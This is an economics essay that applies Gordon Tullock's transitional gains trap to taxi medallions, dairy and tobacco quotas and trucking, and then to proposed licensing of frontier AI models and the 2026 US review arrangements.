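# Tullock's Transitional Gains Trap and the Repeal of AI Licensing and Compute Permits

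## Tullock's argument and its place in public choice

In a transitional gains trap, the holders of a government privilege earn no more from it than they could earn elsewhere, but would lose heavily if the government withdrew it. The American economist Gordon Tullock (1922–2014) described the trap in 1975, using taxi permits as his main example. Tullock was a founder of public choice, a branch of economics that treats voters, officials and politicians as people who mostly pursue their own interests. In *The transitional gains trap*, Carden and Moore (2025) still use the idea to help explain why inefficient institutions last. Some proposals for regulating artificial intelligence would require developers to hold a licence for their most powerful models, or a permit for the computing power that trains them. The trap might make such a rule hard to repeal if a government came to regret it.

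In economics, a rent is income above the amount needed to keep a resource in its present use. If a taxi driver would work for $40,000 a year, and a cap on the number of taxis raises the driver's earnings to $50,000, the extra $10,000 is a rent. Rent seeking means spending money or effort to obtain or keep such income, such as by lobbying, instead of producing something. Capitalization means that the rents people expect in the future are included in an asset's price now. David Henderson, in Econlib's *Gordon Tullock*, uses the example of American corn land. When the government requires ethanol in petrol, corn land becomes more profitable and its price rises. This makes the current owner richer. The next owner pays for the extra profit in the price of the land, earns an ordinary return, and would suffer a capital loss if the requirement ended.

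### From privilege to trap

Tullock's *The Transitional Gains Trap* (1975) sought to explain why so many programmes that appear to help an industry leave the people in it no better off. On the first page, in a line the blogger DBx quotes, Tullock described granting special privileges to influential groups as one of the major activities of modern governments.

A city that limits the number of taxis may have a respectable motive. Kay (2004), in *Nobody wins when there are too few taxis*, accepts that passengers who get into a stranger's car in an unfamiliar town need some protection, and observes that regulation with that purpose tends to expand. Once the cap binds, each cab earns more, and whoever holds a permit at that time collects the rent. Newcomers can earn this income only by buying a permit, so they bid up the price until a permit returns no more than other investments of similar risk.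 A first holder who sells at that price receives all the future rent that buyers expect in a single sum, which is the transitional gain. The buyer gets a normal return, and passengers go on paying the higher fare. If the city then lifts the cap, the loss falls on the current permit holder, who may never have had a windfall.

The gain can also come in stages. Gary Galles explains in the Independent Institute's *Freedom, Fairness, and the Transitional Gains Trap* that when demand for taxis rises under a fixed cap, permit prices rise again, which benefits whoever owns permits at the time.

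Tullock concluded gloomily that the present generation was stuck with the mistakes of earlier ones. His closing advice, reproduced in AdamSmithWorks' *Avoid Traps with Adam Smith and Gordon Tullock* (2023), was that "we should try to avoid getting into this kind of trap". Adam Smith had given much the same warning about tariffs two centuries before, and wanted governments to remove them "slowly, gradually, and after a very long warning". But Smith was concerned about manufacturers whose buildings and equipment had no ready use in another trade, whereas Tullock's taxi owner loses the price of a licence.

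### A permit that yields $10,000 a year

Suppose that a permit brings in a rent R of $10,000 a year without end, and that investors require a return r of 5%. A payment of $10,000 due in one year is worth $10,000/1.05, or $9,524, today. The payment due in two years is worth $9,070, and so on down the line. The whole series adds up to

P = R/r = $10,000/0.05 = $200,000.

A person who receives the permit free gains $200,000 on the day the city creates it. Someone who buys it at that price collects $10,000 a year, a 5% return. Repeal costs whoever holds the permit at the time $200,000.

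Tullock's *Achieving Deregulation* (1978) uses an ordinary supply and demand diagram to show that customers gain more from ending a restriction than permit holders lose. Customers get back the whole rent through lower prices, and they also gain from purchases that the higher price had discouraged. In principle, they could compensate permit holders in full and still be better off, so Tullock advised reformers to buy holders off where they could.

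Now let investors believe that there is a 5% chance each year, q, that the city will abolish permits without compensation. In a year the holder receives R and faces an expected loss of qP. Buyers will pay only a price at which the remainder comes to 5%:

R − qP = rP, so P = R/(r + q) = $10,000/0.10 = $100,000.

Expected repeal weakens the trap because it halves both the transitional gain and the permit value that repeal would destroy. It also changes the buyer's moral position. The buyer earns 10% a year while the permit lasts, and half of that compensates for the risk of repeal, so a buyer who has collected this return has weak grounds for calling repeal a surprise. An expiry date lowers the permit's price for a similar reason.

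The discount lasts only while investors think repeal is possible. If permit holders persuade the city to rule out repeal permanently, the price doubles and each holder gains a further $100,000. They therefore have reason to lobby against even a remote threat of repeal.

### Rent seeking before and after 1975

The 1975 paper grew out of a dispute about how much harm monopoly does. Tullock (2003), in *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept*, recalls that economists who measured the harm in the 1950s and 1960s kept finding tiny amounts. Arnold Harberger's estimate for the United States was 0.07% of national product. Harberger counted the purchases that high prices prevent but left out the higher prices themselves, reasoning that they only move money from customers to owners. In 1967 Tullock pointed out that this omits what firms spend to obtain a monopoly. A firm will spend $99 to secure a monopoly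 profit of $100, and its accounts will then show a profit of only $1. Three journals rejected the 1967 paper, two as wrong and one because its ideas were already well known, before the *Western Economic Journal* published it.

A year later, Tullock and James Buchanan instead asked in "The Dead Hand of Monopoly" why consumers would fail to get an existing monopoly abolished. In 1975, Tullock offered capitalization as a further answer.

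Other economists were studying how privileges arise. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries commonly acquire regulation for their own benefit. Peltzman (1989), in *The Economic Theory of Regulation after a Decade of Deregulation*, sees Stigler's main advance as treating politicians as self-interested, so that interest groups can influence rules by offering them money or other support. Anne Krueger coined the term "rent seeking" in 1974, in a study of import licences that drew on India and Turkey. When import licences are scarce, firms will spend up to the expected rent to get them, on bribes if necessary. Tullock's other 1975 article, "Polluters' Profits and Political Response", written with Buchanan and included with the trap paper in Tullock's *Virginia Political Economy* (2004), explains why firms prefer quotas to taxes. A pollution tax takes money from every firm, whereas a quota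 that divides a smaller output among existing firms raises the price much as a cartel would, and the firms keep the gain.

Accounts of this kind explain why a privilege exists better than they predict its end. In *Economic Rents as a Barrier to Deregulation*, Crandall complains that theories of how regulation transfers wealth do little to predict when and where deregulation will succeed.

*Transitional Gains and Transfers* (Tullock 1986) extends the argument to benefits that require no permit. Alaska had more oil revenue than it could sensibly spend and considered handing out cash. Since any American may move to Alaska, newcomers would have diluted the payments, lowered wages and raised housing costs until life there was no better than life in Seattle. Only the early residents would have gained much. Tullock thought state universities followed the same pattern. The first students in South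 Carolina obtained a scarce mark of upper-class standing. Enrolment then grew until the marginal student did no better than someone who had gone straight to work, while taxpayers kept funding the universities.

The gain disappears here through entry, without anyone buying an asset at a high price, which changes who would lose from repeal. If the state closed its university, current students would suffer, but past graduates would slowly benefit as degrees became scarcer. Tullock thought this case nearly unique. The remedy proposed for Alaska was to use capitalization deliberately, by giving each current resident a transferable certificate for a share of future oil royalties. Residents would have received the full value at once, and outsiders would have had much less reason to move there.

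Tullock concluded that most government transfers are so wasteful that "only the transitional gain is real", and that the cost of rent seeking tends to consume even this gain. The essay still treats escape as possible. Nineteenth-century England had dismantled a thoroughly rent-seeking society, and Tullock thought few research topics were more important than how the reformers built political support.

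### Does a sale make repeal harder?

The argument has a weak step, because repeal would cost an original holder who had kept the permit the same $200,000 it would cost a buyer. A reader of Henderson (2018), a blog post about the Tullock biography, objected that the purchase price is a sunk cost, so rational owners will fight repeal according to how much they can still lose. The market price makes that amount the same for buyer and seller. In Tullock's 1978 article, original and later stockholders suffer alike from deregulation. If a sale does make repeal harder, it must be for some reason other than the size of the owner's potential loss.

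Debt is one candidate. Suppose the buyer borrows $160,000 of the $200,000 purchase price at 5%. Interest takes $8,000 of the $10,000 annual rent and leaves $2,000, a normal return on the buyer's own $40,000. Repeal would end the rent but not the debt, so it could bankrupt this buyer, while a first holder without debts would only be poorer. The lender now has a motive to defend the cap too. The Heritage Foundation's *Taxicab Medallion Systems* counts those who finance medallions (taxi permits in American cities) among the people who collect the rents. Lenders do get hurt when permit values fall. Living Economics reports many foreclosures after medallions became worth less than the loans against them. But borrowing splits the $200,000 loss between buyer and lender without increasing it. A borrower who can walk away from the loan has only $40,000 at risk, less than the first holder had, and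 first holders can borrow against their permits too.

Fairness supports Tullock's case more strongly, mainly through its effect on people other than the owner. Henderson replied to the reader that people feel little guilt about taking back a windfall but rather more about taking something from a person who "paid for it fair and square". Law & Liberty's *The Transitional Gains Trap* points out that many taxi owners never lobbied for the cap. A legislator willing to take a privilege from a favoured insider may hesitate to take it from a driver who spent savings on it. Henderson also suggested that recipients of a windfall treat it as "house money", the gambler's term for winnings, and so defend it less fiercely. The reader doubted this and cited failed replications in psychology. The point about guilt requires only that voters and officials care how an owner acquired an asset, so it does not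 depend on a laboratory effect. It is weaker where the purchase price already reflected a good chance of repeal.

In *Policy Persistence*, a working paper whose final version appeared in 1999, Coate and Morris (1995) offer an explanation that relies on neither guilt nor loss aversion. They start from a gap in the usual account of interest groups. If farmers have enough influence to keep a subsidy, they presumably had enough to obtain it, so its earlier introduction doesn't help explain why it survives. For the introduction to matter, having the policy must somehow increase what its beneficiaries will pay to keep it.

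In their model, a firm can operate in sector A or sector B, and a government policy makes B more profitable. Changing sectors costs s. For a firm in A, the policy is worth the extra profit in B minus s, because the firm must move to benefit. A firm already in B would have to pay s to leave if the policy ended, so the policy is worth the extra profit plus s, which is 2s more than it is worth to a firm in A. Suppose that profits under the policy are 100 in A and 130 in B, and that moving costs 10. The firm will pay a politician up to 20 for the policy if it starts in A and up to 40 if it starts in B. The politician cares about national wealth as well as contributions, and asks less of a firm in B because ending the policy would force a costly move. If the politician's price is 50 when the firm starts in A and 25 when it starts in B, the firm will pay enough to keep an existing policy but not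 to get a new one. If moving were free, the firm's starting sector would not affect the outcome.

The switching costs that matter to Coate and Morris are what people sink into adapting to a privilege, such as a factory in a protected industry or training for a restricted trade. The price of a permit is not such a cost, because a driver who buys one takes on exactly the stake that the seller gives up. Their argument is closer to Smith's concern about buildings and equipment than to Tullock's about resale, and it gives a sounder reason to expect a privilege to last. It implies that repeal would become harder over the years even if no permit were ever sold.

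The model conveniently assumes that a single firm benefits from the policy and that citizens do not lobby, because each loses too little to organise. If citizens could bid against the firm, the harmful policy would fail, and if many firms benefited, each might leave the others to pay for lobbying. The model also yields results that Tullock's paper does not. A politician may refuse a measure that would help everybody for a while, knowing that a successor will keep it after that. Persistence can also help reformers. If a foreign lender pays a government to suspend the policy for one period, the firm moves to A and may no longer find it worthwhile to pay for the policy's return.

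Munger (2018), in *Tullock and the welfare costs of corruption*, emphasizes the difficulty of making a credible bargain. Passengers would gain more from repeal than permit holders would lose, so a deal should be possible, but holders cannot trust any promise of compensation. This gives every holder a reason to resist, whether or not the permit has ever been sold.

### What repeal recovers, and who profits from the threat of it

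Even if a reformer defeats the permit holders, repeal may recover less than the privilege cost the economy. McCormick, Shughart and Tollison (1984) drew this conclusion from Tullock's 1967 point in *The Disinterest in Deregulation*. If rivals spent the permit's full $200,000 value on lobbying to get it, repeal cannot recover those resources. Suppose the trips that high fares prevent would be worth a net $1,000 a year, or $20,000 in present value. The privilege has then cost the economy $220,000, and repeal restores only the $20,000, or one eleventh. Passengers also gain $200,000, but that is a transfer from the holders. This may explain why officials who think about total welfare have little enthusiasm for repeal. It does not explain why passengers, who would gain $220,000 in all, fail to act. One possible reason is that each of them has only a small sum at stake.

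Aidt and Hillman (2008), in *Enduring Rents*, reply that rents rarely stay with one winner forever. In their model, the holder can lose the privilege, and rivals then compete for it again. A perpetual rent of $10,000 a year, with the first payment immediate, is worth $210,000 at 5% interest. If the holder has a 90% chance of keeping it from one year to the next, and a new contest follows every loss, contestants will spend only $70,000 in the first round. They will spend the other $140,000, in present value, in later rounds. Repeal straight after the first contest would save that $140,000 if it lasted. If people expect the privilege to come back, some will prepare to compete for it.

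Tullock thought that creating these privileges was a mistake, but Holcombe (2019), in *Transitional gains and rent extraction*, argues that it can benefit the people who create them. Holcombe combines the trap with Fred McChesney's theory of rent extraction, in which politicians collect payments for leaving private income alone. An owner with $200,000 in a permit is a good target, because a legislator who could abolish the permit can demand payment for keeping it. If each holder pays $2,000 a year in contributions to protect the cap, the net rent drops to $8,000 and the price of the permit to $160,000. The legislator has little reason to end this arrangement. Governments can also take the gain openly by selling permits. According to the Robert Schalkenbach Foundation, New York City raised $855 million from taxi medallions this way between 2004 and 2014.

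Official posts can carry a capitalized price too. Munger cites a press report from India that a junior engineer's job at a development authority cost 10 million rupees in bribes, because the job brought a share of the bribes that builders pay. An engineer who bought the post at that price would lose heavily if reform ended the bribes.

Holcombe's argument works only if holders take the threat of repeal seriously, but in Tullock's account repeal looks too painful to attempt. Both can be right if repeal is unlikely but possible. Legislators then profit from keeping q above zero without ever going through with repeal.

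## What happened when governments tried to end valuable privileges

The economist Donald Wittman found the trap puzzling, because the winners from repeal should be able to buy out the losers. Economists usually answer that such deals cost too much to arrange. In *No transitional gains traps?* (2012), Eric Crampton doubted that this was true of Canadian dairy farming, where quotas limit how much milk each farm may sell and tariffs keep out foreign milk. The government could abolish both, pay off the quota holders with borrowed money, and repay the loan with a tax low enough to leave milk slightly cheaper than before.

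Crampton thought voters would block the plan. One newspaper reader saw it only as a scheme to "TAX dairy to make it even more expensive". Shoppers already pay farmers through the price of milk, but few know it. Martha Hall Findlay, who was seeking the leadership of Canada's Liberal Party, had proposed a similar buyout and observed that dairy farmers were too few to decide many seats. Crampton worried more about their advertising than their votes, and expected them to threaten a campaign against imported milk to bargain for a bigger payment.

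Buyouts are also hard to finance. The taxi permit that yields $10,000 a year sells for $200,000. If the city borrows that amount at 5% to buy it, the interest is $10,000 a year. Taxing the same passengers to cover the interest would push fares back to about their old level, so the passengers would gain nothing and the city would never repay the loan. Milk is a better candidate for a buyout, because free trade would also replace expensive Canadian production with cheaper imports. A buyout is also easier where fear of repeal has lowered the permit's price. If the taxi permit sold for $100,000, the interest would be $5,000 in the first year, and the same tax would repay the loan in about 14 years.

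That discount disappears if holders expect to be paid. Kaplow (2003), in *Transition Policy*, accepts that compensation can reduce taxi owners' resistance, but warns that the prospect of it encourages people to seek privileges in the first place. A new permit known to last ten years and yield $10,000 a year is worth about $77,000 today. If the city is also expected to pay $200,000 when the permit ends, the permit is worth $200,000 from the start, and applicants have reason to spend far more on lobbying for it. Kaplow adds that politically influential losers are the most likely to be compensated, whether the reform is good or bad. Mark Ramseyer and Minoru Nakazato had argued that guaranteed relief would reduce lobbying over repeal. Kaplow replies that they took the original privilege as given and so left out the lobbying that created it.

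Long notice costs the government less but does less for the holder. If the city announced repeal ten years ahead, the value of the $200,000 permit would fall to $77,000 that day. The city would have to give 47 years' notice to keep the loss to 10%. Kaplow prefers cash to delay for the same amount of relief, because delay prolongs the harm the reform is meant to end. Governments nevertheless use delays, phase-ins and exemptions much more often than cash.

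### Canadian dairy quota

Canada built its dairy system in the early 1970s and gave the first farmers their quota free. Farmers now trade quota in units of one kilogram of butterfat a day, roughly the output of one cow. Ontario and Quebec cap the price at C$24,000 per unit, which makes the quota of a 100-cow farm worth about C$2.4 million. In Alberta, which has no cap, the price has passed C$50,000.

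Trade agreements have opened small parts of this market. In 2019 the government promised dairy farmers C$1.75 billion for the effects of agreements with Europe and Pacific countries, but left the quota system in place. A partial opening like this shares the rent with holders of import permits without ending it, so they now have something to lose too. According to Mussell (2026), in *A Slice of the Market*, permit holders can earn rents by buying cheese at world prices and selling it at Canadian prices.

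Canada's Parliament has since made further opening harder. Its Bill *C-202* (2025), introduced on 29 May and given royal assent on 26 June, forbids the trade minister to make any treaty commitment that would increase import quotas for dairy products, poultry or eggs. Prime Minister Mark Carney had called such a law unnecessary during the election campaign, according to the C.D. Howe Institute's *New supply management law ties the hands of our trade negotiators*. Every party in the House of Commons still supported it. The protection is limited because a later Parliament can repeal the law by an ordinary vote. Trade experts cited in The Western Producer's *Dairy could sour U.S. trade talks* said that negotiators could still discuss dairy.

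The United States tested this resolve in August 2026 by threatening 50% tariffs on a range of Canadian goods. Morrison (2026), in *Dairy farmers warn against concessions as U.S. tariff deadline looms*, reports that the farmers' association urged the government to concede nothing, although other industries would have borne much of the cost. President Trump then announced a deal and paused the tariffs, while Carney said only that the talks were moving towards an agreement. According to Smith (2026), in *Negotiators work on fine print of deal that would spare Canada*, the Canadian minister Dominic LeBlanc said that the dairy system remained "entirely intact", while the White House said Canada had committed to removing unfair treatment of American dairy products. Fortune (2026) quotes Trump as saying that tariffs on American farmers would go "down to zero". Percival (2026), in *Canada signs new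 deals with China after Trump drops trade demand*, reports that significant differences remained in November. Farmers have so far kept their quota despite unusually strong foreign pressure.

### Tobacco, trucking and Dublin taxis

American tobacco growers did accept a buyout. From the 1930s, federal quotas limited how much leaf farmers could sell, and many owners leased their quotas to other farmers. The system was already failing when Congress ended it in October 2004. Cigarette makers had turned to cheaper foreign leaf, and the government had cut the main quotas by about half since 1997. Owners therefore had good reason to want cash for their shrinking quotas.

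Congress paid tobacco quota owners $7 a pound and active growers $3 a pound, in instalments over ten years. A farmer who owned and grew 10,000 pounds of quota received $100,000, while the quota became worthless. Congress capped the programme at about $10 billion and financed it through charges on tobacco manufacturers and importers. Smokers presumably paid much of this through cigarette prices, so the buyout avoided the visible tax that Crampton thought voters would reject. Leaf prices fell, and the number of farms growing tobacco dropped from about 57,000 in 2002 to 16,000 in 2007.

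Trucking companies got much less compensation. They had once needed certificates from the Interstate Commerce Commission to carry particular goods on particular routes in the United States. The commission issued few new ones, so companies bought existing certificates, some for hundreds of thousands of dollars. The Motor Carrier Act of July 1980 made new certificates easy to obtain, and the old ones lost nearly all their value. That December, the body that sets American accounting standards told companies to write them off. Congress offered no buyout, but a year later it let owners deduct what they had paid for certificates from their taxable income over five years. The deduction offset part of the loss for companies with enough taxable profit to use it.

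The established companies and the Teamsters, the drivers' union, opposed deregulation. But their position had weakened before Congress voted, because new commissioners had begun to approve most applications in the late 1970s. By 1980 a certificate was already a riskier asset, and defeating the bill would not have restored its old value. Large shippers, who paid the regulated rates, were also organised enough to lobby for deregulation.

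Dublin is harder to reconcile with the trap, because its taxi licences were still valuable when the limit on their number ended. In 2004, Kay described the city's solution to its taxi shortage as giving new licences to established operators, who could sell them to newcomers. The Irish government had adopted that plan, but the High Court struck it down in October 2000 after a challenge by drivers of hackneys, cars that passengers must book in advance. The judge held that the minister had no power to limit licence numbers for the benefit of existing holders, and that reserving the new licences for them discriminated against citizens of other European Union countries.

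After the court's ruling, the government could have asked parliament for a new power to limit taxi numbers, but in November 2000 it chose to license any qualified applicant for IR£5,000. Existing licences had been selling for around IR£80,000. Taxi drivers went on strike and then sued, and in 2001 the High Court rejected their claim, reasoning that a licence's value had always depended on rules that could change. Dublin had about 2,700 taxis before the reform and more than 8,000 two years later. The state refused to compensate holders for the lost value of their licences, but in 2002 an official panel recommended payments of €3,000 to €15,000 for those in severe hardship. Most of the loss stayed with people who had bought at the old price, an outcome that is supposed to make repeal politically impossible.

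### New York's medallions

New York has limited the number of yellow taxis since 1937. Kay put the price of a medallion at about $250,000 in 2004, and the number of cabs had barely changed in 60 years. Meyer reports in *The Public Choice Legacy of Gordon Tullock* that one had sold for $1.26 million by 2013. He calculates that medallion prices rose by more than 2,700% from 1975 to 2013, compared with 1,675% for the Dow Jones share index and 850% for gold.

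Scarcity alone does not explain the last part of this rise. To return 5% a year, a $1.26 million medallion would have to earn $63,000 in annual rent. Brian Rosenthal's 2019 *New York Times* investigation found that drivers' incomes barely changed while medallion prices rose fivefold, and that lenders offered buyers enormous loans on reckless terms. Some owners were therefore paying for rents that the taxi could not earn. The price would probably have fallen eventually even without new competition, so not all of the collapse can be counted as the loss of a privilege.

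Uber arrived in 2011. City law still reserved street hails for taxis with medallions (and, from 2013, for green cabs outside central Manhattan), but it had long allowed other licensed cars to carry passengers who booked ahead. Kay had noticed in 2004 that such cars partly made up for Britain's shortage of taxis, and thought them fine for local people who planned their journeys. Phone apps let passengers book a car within minutes, which gave them most of what a street hail offered, and the companies could add cars without buying medallions. By 2018, medallions were selling for less than $200,000, and some later sold for under $100,000.

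At least eight drivers died by suicide in 2018 as medallion values plummeted, according to Khalifeh (2026), in *Fare hikes on yellow taxi cabs could keep drivers out of poverty*. That August the city stopped issuing most new licences for app-based cars. This came too late to restore the price of a medallion, and it gave holders of existing app-car licences an interest in keeping the new restriction.

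In November 2021, after drivers went on hunger strike, the city agreed with Marblegate, the largest lender, to reduce medallion owners' eligible loans to no more than $200,000. A city grant paid $30,000 of this, and the city guaranteed the remaining $170,000. Because the relief was based on debt, an owner who had paid for a medallion in full got nothing, despite losing as much on the asset as an indebted neighbour. The city did not buy any medallions back. It is now liable if borrowers default, so it has its own financial reason to protect the medallion's remaining value.

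Kay claimed that the New York taxi trade "cannot now be deregulated" because doing so would wipe out the savings of owner-drivers. As a forecast about the law, this has held up well. The city still requires medallions, and loan payments on them are still among a yellow cab's running costs in 2026. Kay also called the harm from such licensing irreversible, but that forecast failed, because passengers got many more cars. Owner-drivers lost their savings even without deregulation. Politicians left an older category of licence open while companies expanded through it, and in 2015 the mayor dropped a proposal to cap the growth of app-based cars after a public campaign by Uber.

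The drivers who remain have also borne the costs. Khalifeh reports that the average yellow cab driver takes home between $40,000 and $58,000 a year before tax. Drivers who never owned a medallion suffered too. In *Driving to death* (2026), Khalifeh describes Babacar Dem, a taxi driver since 2001 who had contracted to pay a medallion company at least $800 a week towards owning a cab. Dem had fallen about $3,800 behind before he died at work in August 2026.

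### Useful restrictions and the choice of cases

A restriction that looks like a pure privilege may also do some good, and then a trap isn't needed to explain why it survives. *Specialized Assets and Taxi Regulation* (Gallick and Sisk, 1984), a US Federal Trade Commission staff paper, makes this argument for taxis. Passengers in a hurry cannot easily compare fares, and visitors cannot tell whether the driver is taking a needlessly long route. Fixed fares help with both problems, but they also tempt drivers to refuse unprofitable trips and neglect their cars, so the city needs a way to punish offenders.

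Gallick and Sisk argue that the medallion serves as a bond. Suppose that a cab is worth $15,000, a medallion is worth $50,000, and each should return 10% a year. A month's suspension would then cost a driver $542 with a medallion, compared with $125 without one. Other drivers gain customers from the suspension, so they will help to enforce it. Gallick and Sisk point to Seattle, which deregulated taxis in 1979. At the airport, drivers refused short trips and quoted different fares. At the railway station, they loitered inside looking for passengers, and independent drivers clashed with the cheaper taxi fleets. The authorities then brought back some controls. Deregulation appeared to work for cabs ordered by radio.

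This is a good argument for a bond, but a weak defence of New York's cap. A month's suspension of a $1.26 million medallion would cost $10,500 in lost return, far more than the bond in Gallick and Sisk's example. They expect regulators to issue more medallions as demand grows, to hold their real value steady, but New York issued very few. Ride-hailing apps also weakened the original case for regulation by quoting the fare in advance and recording the route.

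These five cases are also a poor sample. Writers on the trap pick restrictions that became notorious, and there is little to write about when a government withdraws a privilege before it becomes valuable. The sample therefore probably makes repeal look rarer than it is. The cases can't show how often governments repeal privileges, but they do allow some comparison of the circumstances in which repeal happened.

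### When privileges fell

A high price alone did not protect a privilege. Dublin taxi licences and New York medallions were near their peak prices when trouble began. In trucking and tobacco, the holders' position had already weakened, which made them easier to defeat or more willing to settle.

All four privileges that fell had organised opponents with money at stake. Shippers wanted cheaper freight, cigarette makers wanted cheaper leaf, hackney drivers wanted taxi licences, and Uber wanted New York's passengers. Canadian milk drinkers have no comparable group acting for them. The best-organised opponents of the dairy quota are American exporters, whose pressure helped unite Canada's parties in support of the quota.

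Whether anyone could act without the holders' consent also mattered. Irish judges did not depend on taxi drivers' votes, and American trucking commissioners could approve new certificates before Congress changed the law. Uber needed only a type of licence that the city already issued. Competitors cannot get around Canada's dairy farmers in this way, because tariffs block imports and quotas cover domestic milk, so the farmers' opponents have to win in Parliament or in a trade negotiation.

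Compensation secured agreement in advance only for tobacco, where the asset was shrinking and manufacturers supplied the money. In trucking, Dublin and New York, compensation came after the loss and covered only part of it. A privilege could therefore fall without full compensation, but many recent buyers in those three cases lost heavily.

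## Would AI licences become impossible to repeal?

A transitional gains trap is less certain with AI licences than with taxi medallions. Under most proposals, any developer whose model passes the required tests would get a licence, so the number of licences would not be fixed. Each licence would also belong to one company or one model, and the holder could not simply sell it. A rent could arise only if the tests were costly, slow or arbitrary enough to keep rivals out, and it would have to be capitalized in something other than the licence. Applying Tullock's trap to AI is an inference from the economics that depends on both conditions being met.

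### Who wanted licences, and who objected

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to take the licence away. That July, Markus Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, published "Frontier AI Regulation". The paper proposed safety standards and reporting duties for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the time. It offered licensing as one way to enforce the standards, and acknowledged that regulation could entrench large firms.

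The heads of the leading companies now broadly favour such a system. In *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, Constantin (2026) describes plans that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic published over five weeks in the summer of 2026. All three want outsiders to test frontier models before release. They also want a single US-led body to set standards, certify compliance and restrict access to models it considers too dangerous. They disagree about how much power the government should have. Amodei wants a federal agency like the one that regulates American aviation, with the power to block a release outright.

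Critics have suspected since Altman's testimony that licensing would protect OpenAI from competitors. Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism* calls AI regulation a "Baptists and bootleggers" problem. The phrase comes from American bans on Sunday alcohol sales, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers supported because the bans closed their legal competitors for the day. Altman, however, told the senators that the rules should apply to leaders such as OpenAI and Google and spare smaller companies. This counts against the suspicion, but a small company would still need a licence once it became a serious rival.

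The economist Lynne Kiesling objected that licensing raises rivals' costs. If compliance cost every developer $50 million a year, a company with $10 billion in sales would spend 0.5% of its revenue on it, while a challenger with $100 million would spend 50%. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, likewise warned that licences could become barriers to entry. The policy analyst Dean Ball and the philosopher Thomas Metcalf were more concerned about regulatory capture, in which the industry shapes the rules to serve itself.

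If these critics are right, licensing protects incumbents. Tullock also claimed that buyers of taxi permits pay for this protection in advance and then fight to keep it. An AI licence could protect incumbents without giving them a reason to defend it. If the large developer in the example spends $50 million a year on compliance and earns only $30 million more because the challenger has given up, the rule has reduced competition but left the developer $20 million a year worse off. Its shareholders would gain from repeal. A trap arises only if the extra profit exceeds the cost of complying and investors expect that profit to last.

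### How the rent would reach shareholders

Investors can buy shares in a company even if its licence cannot be sold. A developer might earn $4 billion a year in an open market, but $5 billion if licensing keeps rivals out. If investors require a 5% return and expect the higher profits to continue, the company is worth $100 billion, of which $20 billion is capitalized rent. With a billion shares, each costs $100, including $20 for the rent. The transitional gain goes to the people who own the company when investors first expect the law to pass, which may be well before it takes effect.

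Suppose that the founders and early backers sell a fifth of the company in a stock-market listing. They receive $20 billion, including $4 billion for future rent. The new shareholders earn a normal 5% return and would lose $20 a share if the government repealed the licence. Employees who accept shares at that price as part of their pay are in the same position. But the early owners would still hold 80% and bear $16 billion of the loss. Most of the loss would therefore fall on people who had received the windfall, at least until they sold more shares.

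Shareholders also differ from taxi drivers in how much they have at stake. A driver may have put all of their savings into one medallion. A pension fund that owns a little of every large company has less reason to resist repeal, because it also owns businesses that buy AI services, and those businesses would benefit from lower prices. Founders, managers and employees with much of their wealth in one developer would have more reason to resist, and they also control its lobbying. Voters may feel less guilty about their losses than about a driver's.

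Frontier developers can organise resistance to repeal more easily because there are few of them. Three or four companies can agree on a joint campaign or each pay for their own, so they are close to the single beneficiary in Coate and Morris's model.

Researchers can use share prices to test whether investors are paying for protection. An event study compares a company's return with the market's when news about a rule arrives. Nancy Rose used the method in a 1985 study of American trucking and found that deregulation lowered the value of general-freight carriers, so investors had apparently been counting on the protection.

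The same test would be harder for AI. Anthropic had no listed shares when the US government restricted its models in June 2026, so it had no share price to study. For a diversified company worth $4 trillion, a $20 billion rent would be 0.5% of its value, and daily price movements could hide it. News of licensing also tends to come with news about dangerous capabilities, which may itself raise or lower the share price. A cleaner test would compare developers just above and just below a licensing threshold when lawmakers unexpectedly changed it.

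### American control of releases in 2026

The United States has come close to licensing models without passing a law. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to submit powerful models for government review before release. The order expressly did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But on 12 June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the public lost access to both, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The Next Web (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive had raised security concerns with the Treasury Secretary.

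At the government's request, but without a formal order, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 on 26 June to roughly 20 government-approved partners. Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. Twelve days later, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad release. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report, cites people familiar with the matter who said officials had begun to decide which companies could use the newest models. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not give approvals for private companies' releases.

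The administration finished a framework for reviewing models in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) complained in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or who had access to it. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, calls the system licensing in all but name. The label seems fair for June and July, when developers had strong reason to think a refusal would hurt them.

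The government has since put more emphasis on promises. Six companies signed an accord on 29 September, which The Straits Times (2026) describes as voluntary in *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*. Duball presents it as a continuation of self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

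This arrangement has probably created little rent for anyone to capitalize. A company that gets one model approved has no right to release the next, and investors cannot value a right under rules they have not seen. The roughly 20 partners that received GPT-5.6 early may have benefited, but their advantage lasted less than two weeks.

Holcombe's account of rent extraction fits these events better, because officials who can stop a profitable release can ask for something in return for allowing it. The Center for American Progress worries that a president could hold back one company's model while allowing a competitor's, perhaps because the president's family had invested in the competitor. That would be a serious abuse, but it would give the favoured company a lasting asset only if investors expected the favour to continue.

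A law could make permission more dependable. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills before Congress in early December, all of which would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and could limit how fast developers increase a model's capabilities or the resources used to build it.

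Published criteria and a right to go to court would protect developers from favouritism. They would also help new companies get approved, which would reduce the rent. But if newcomers could not afford to meet the criteria, legal certainty would make the established developers' advantage more valuable, because investors could count on it for longer.

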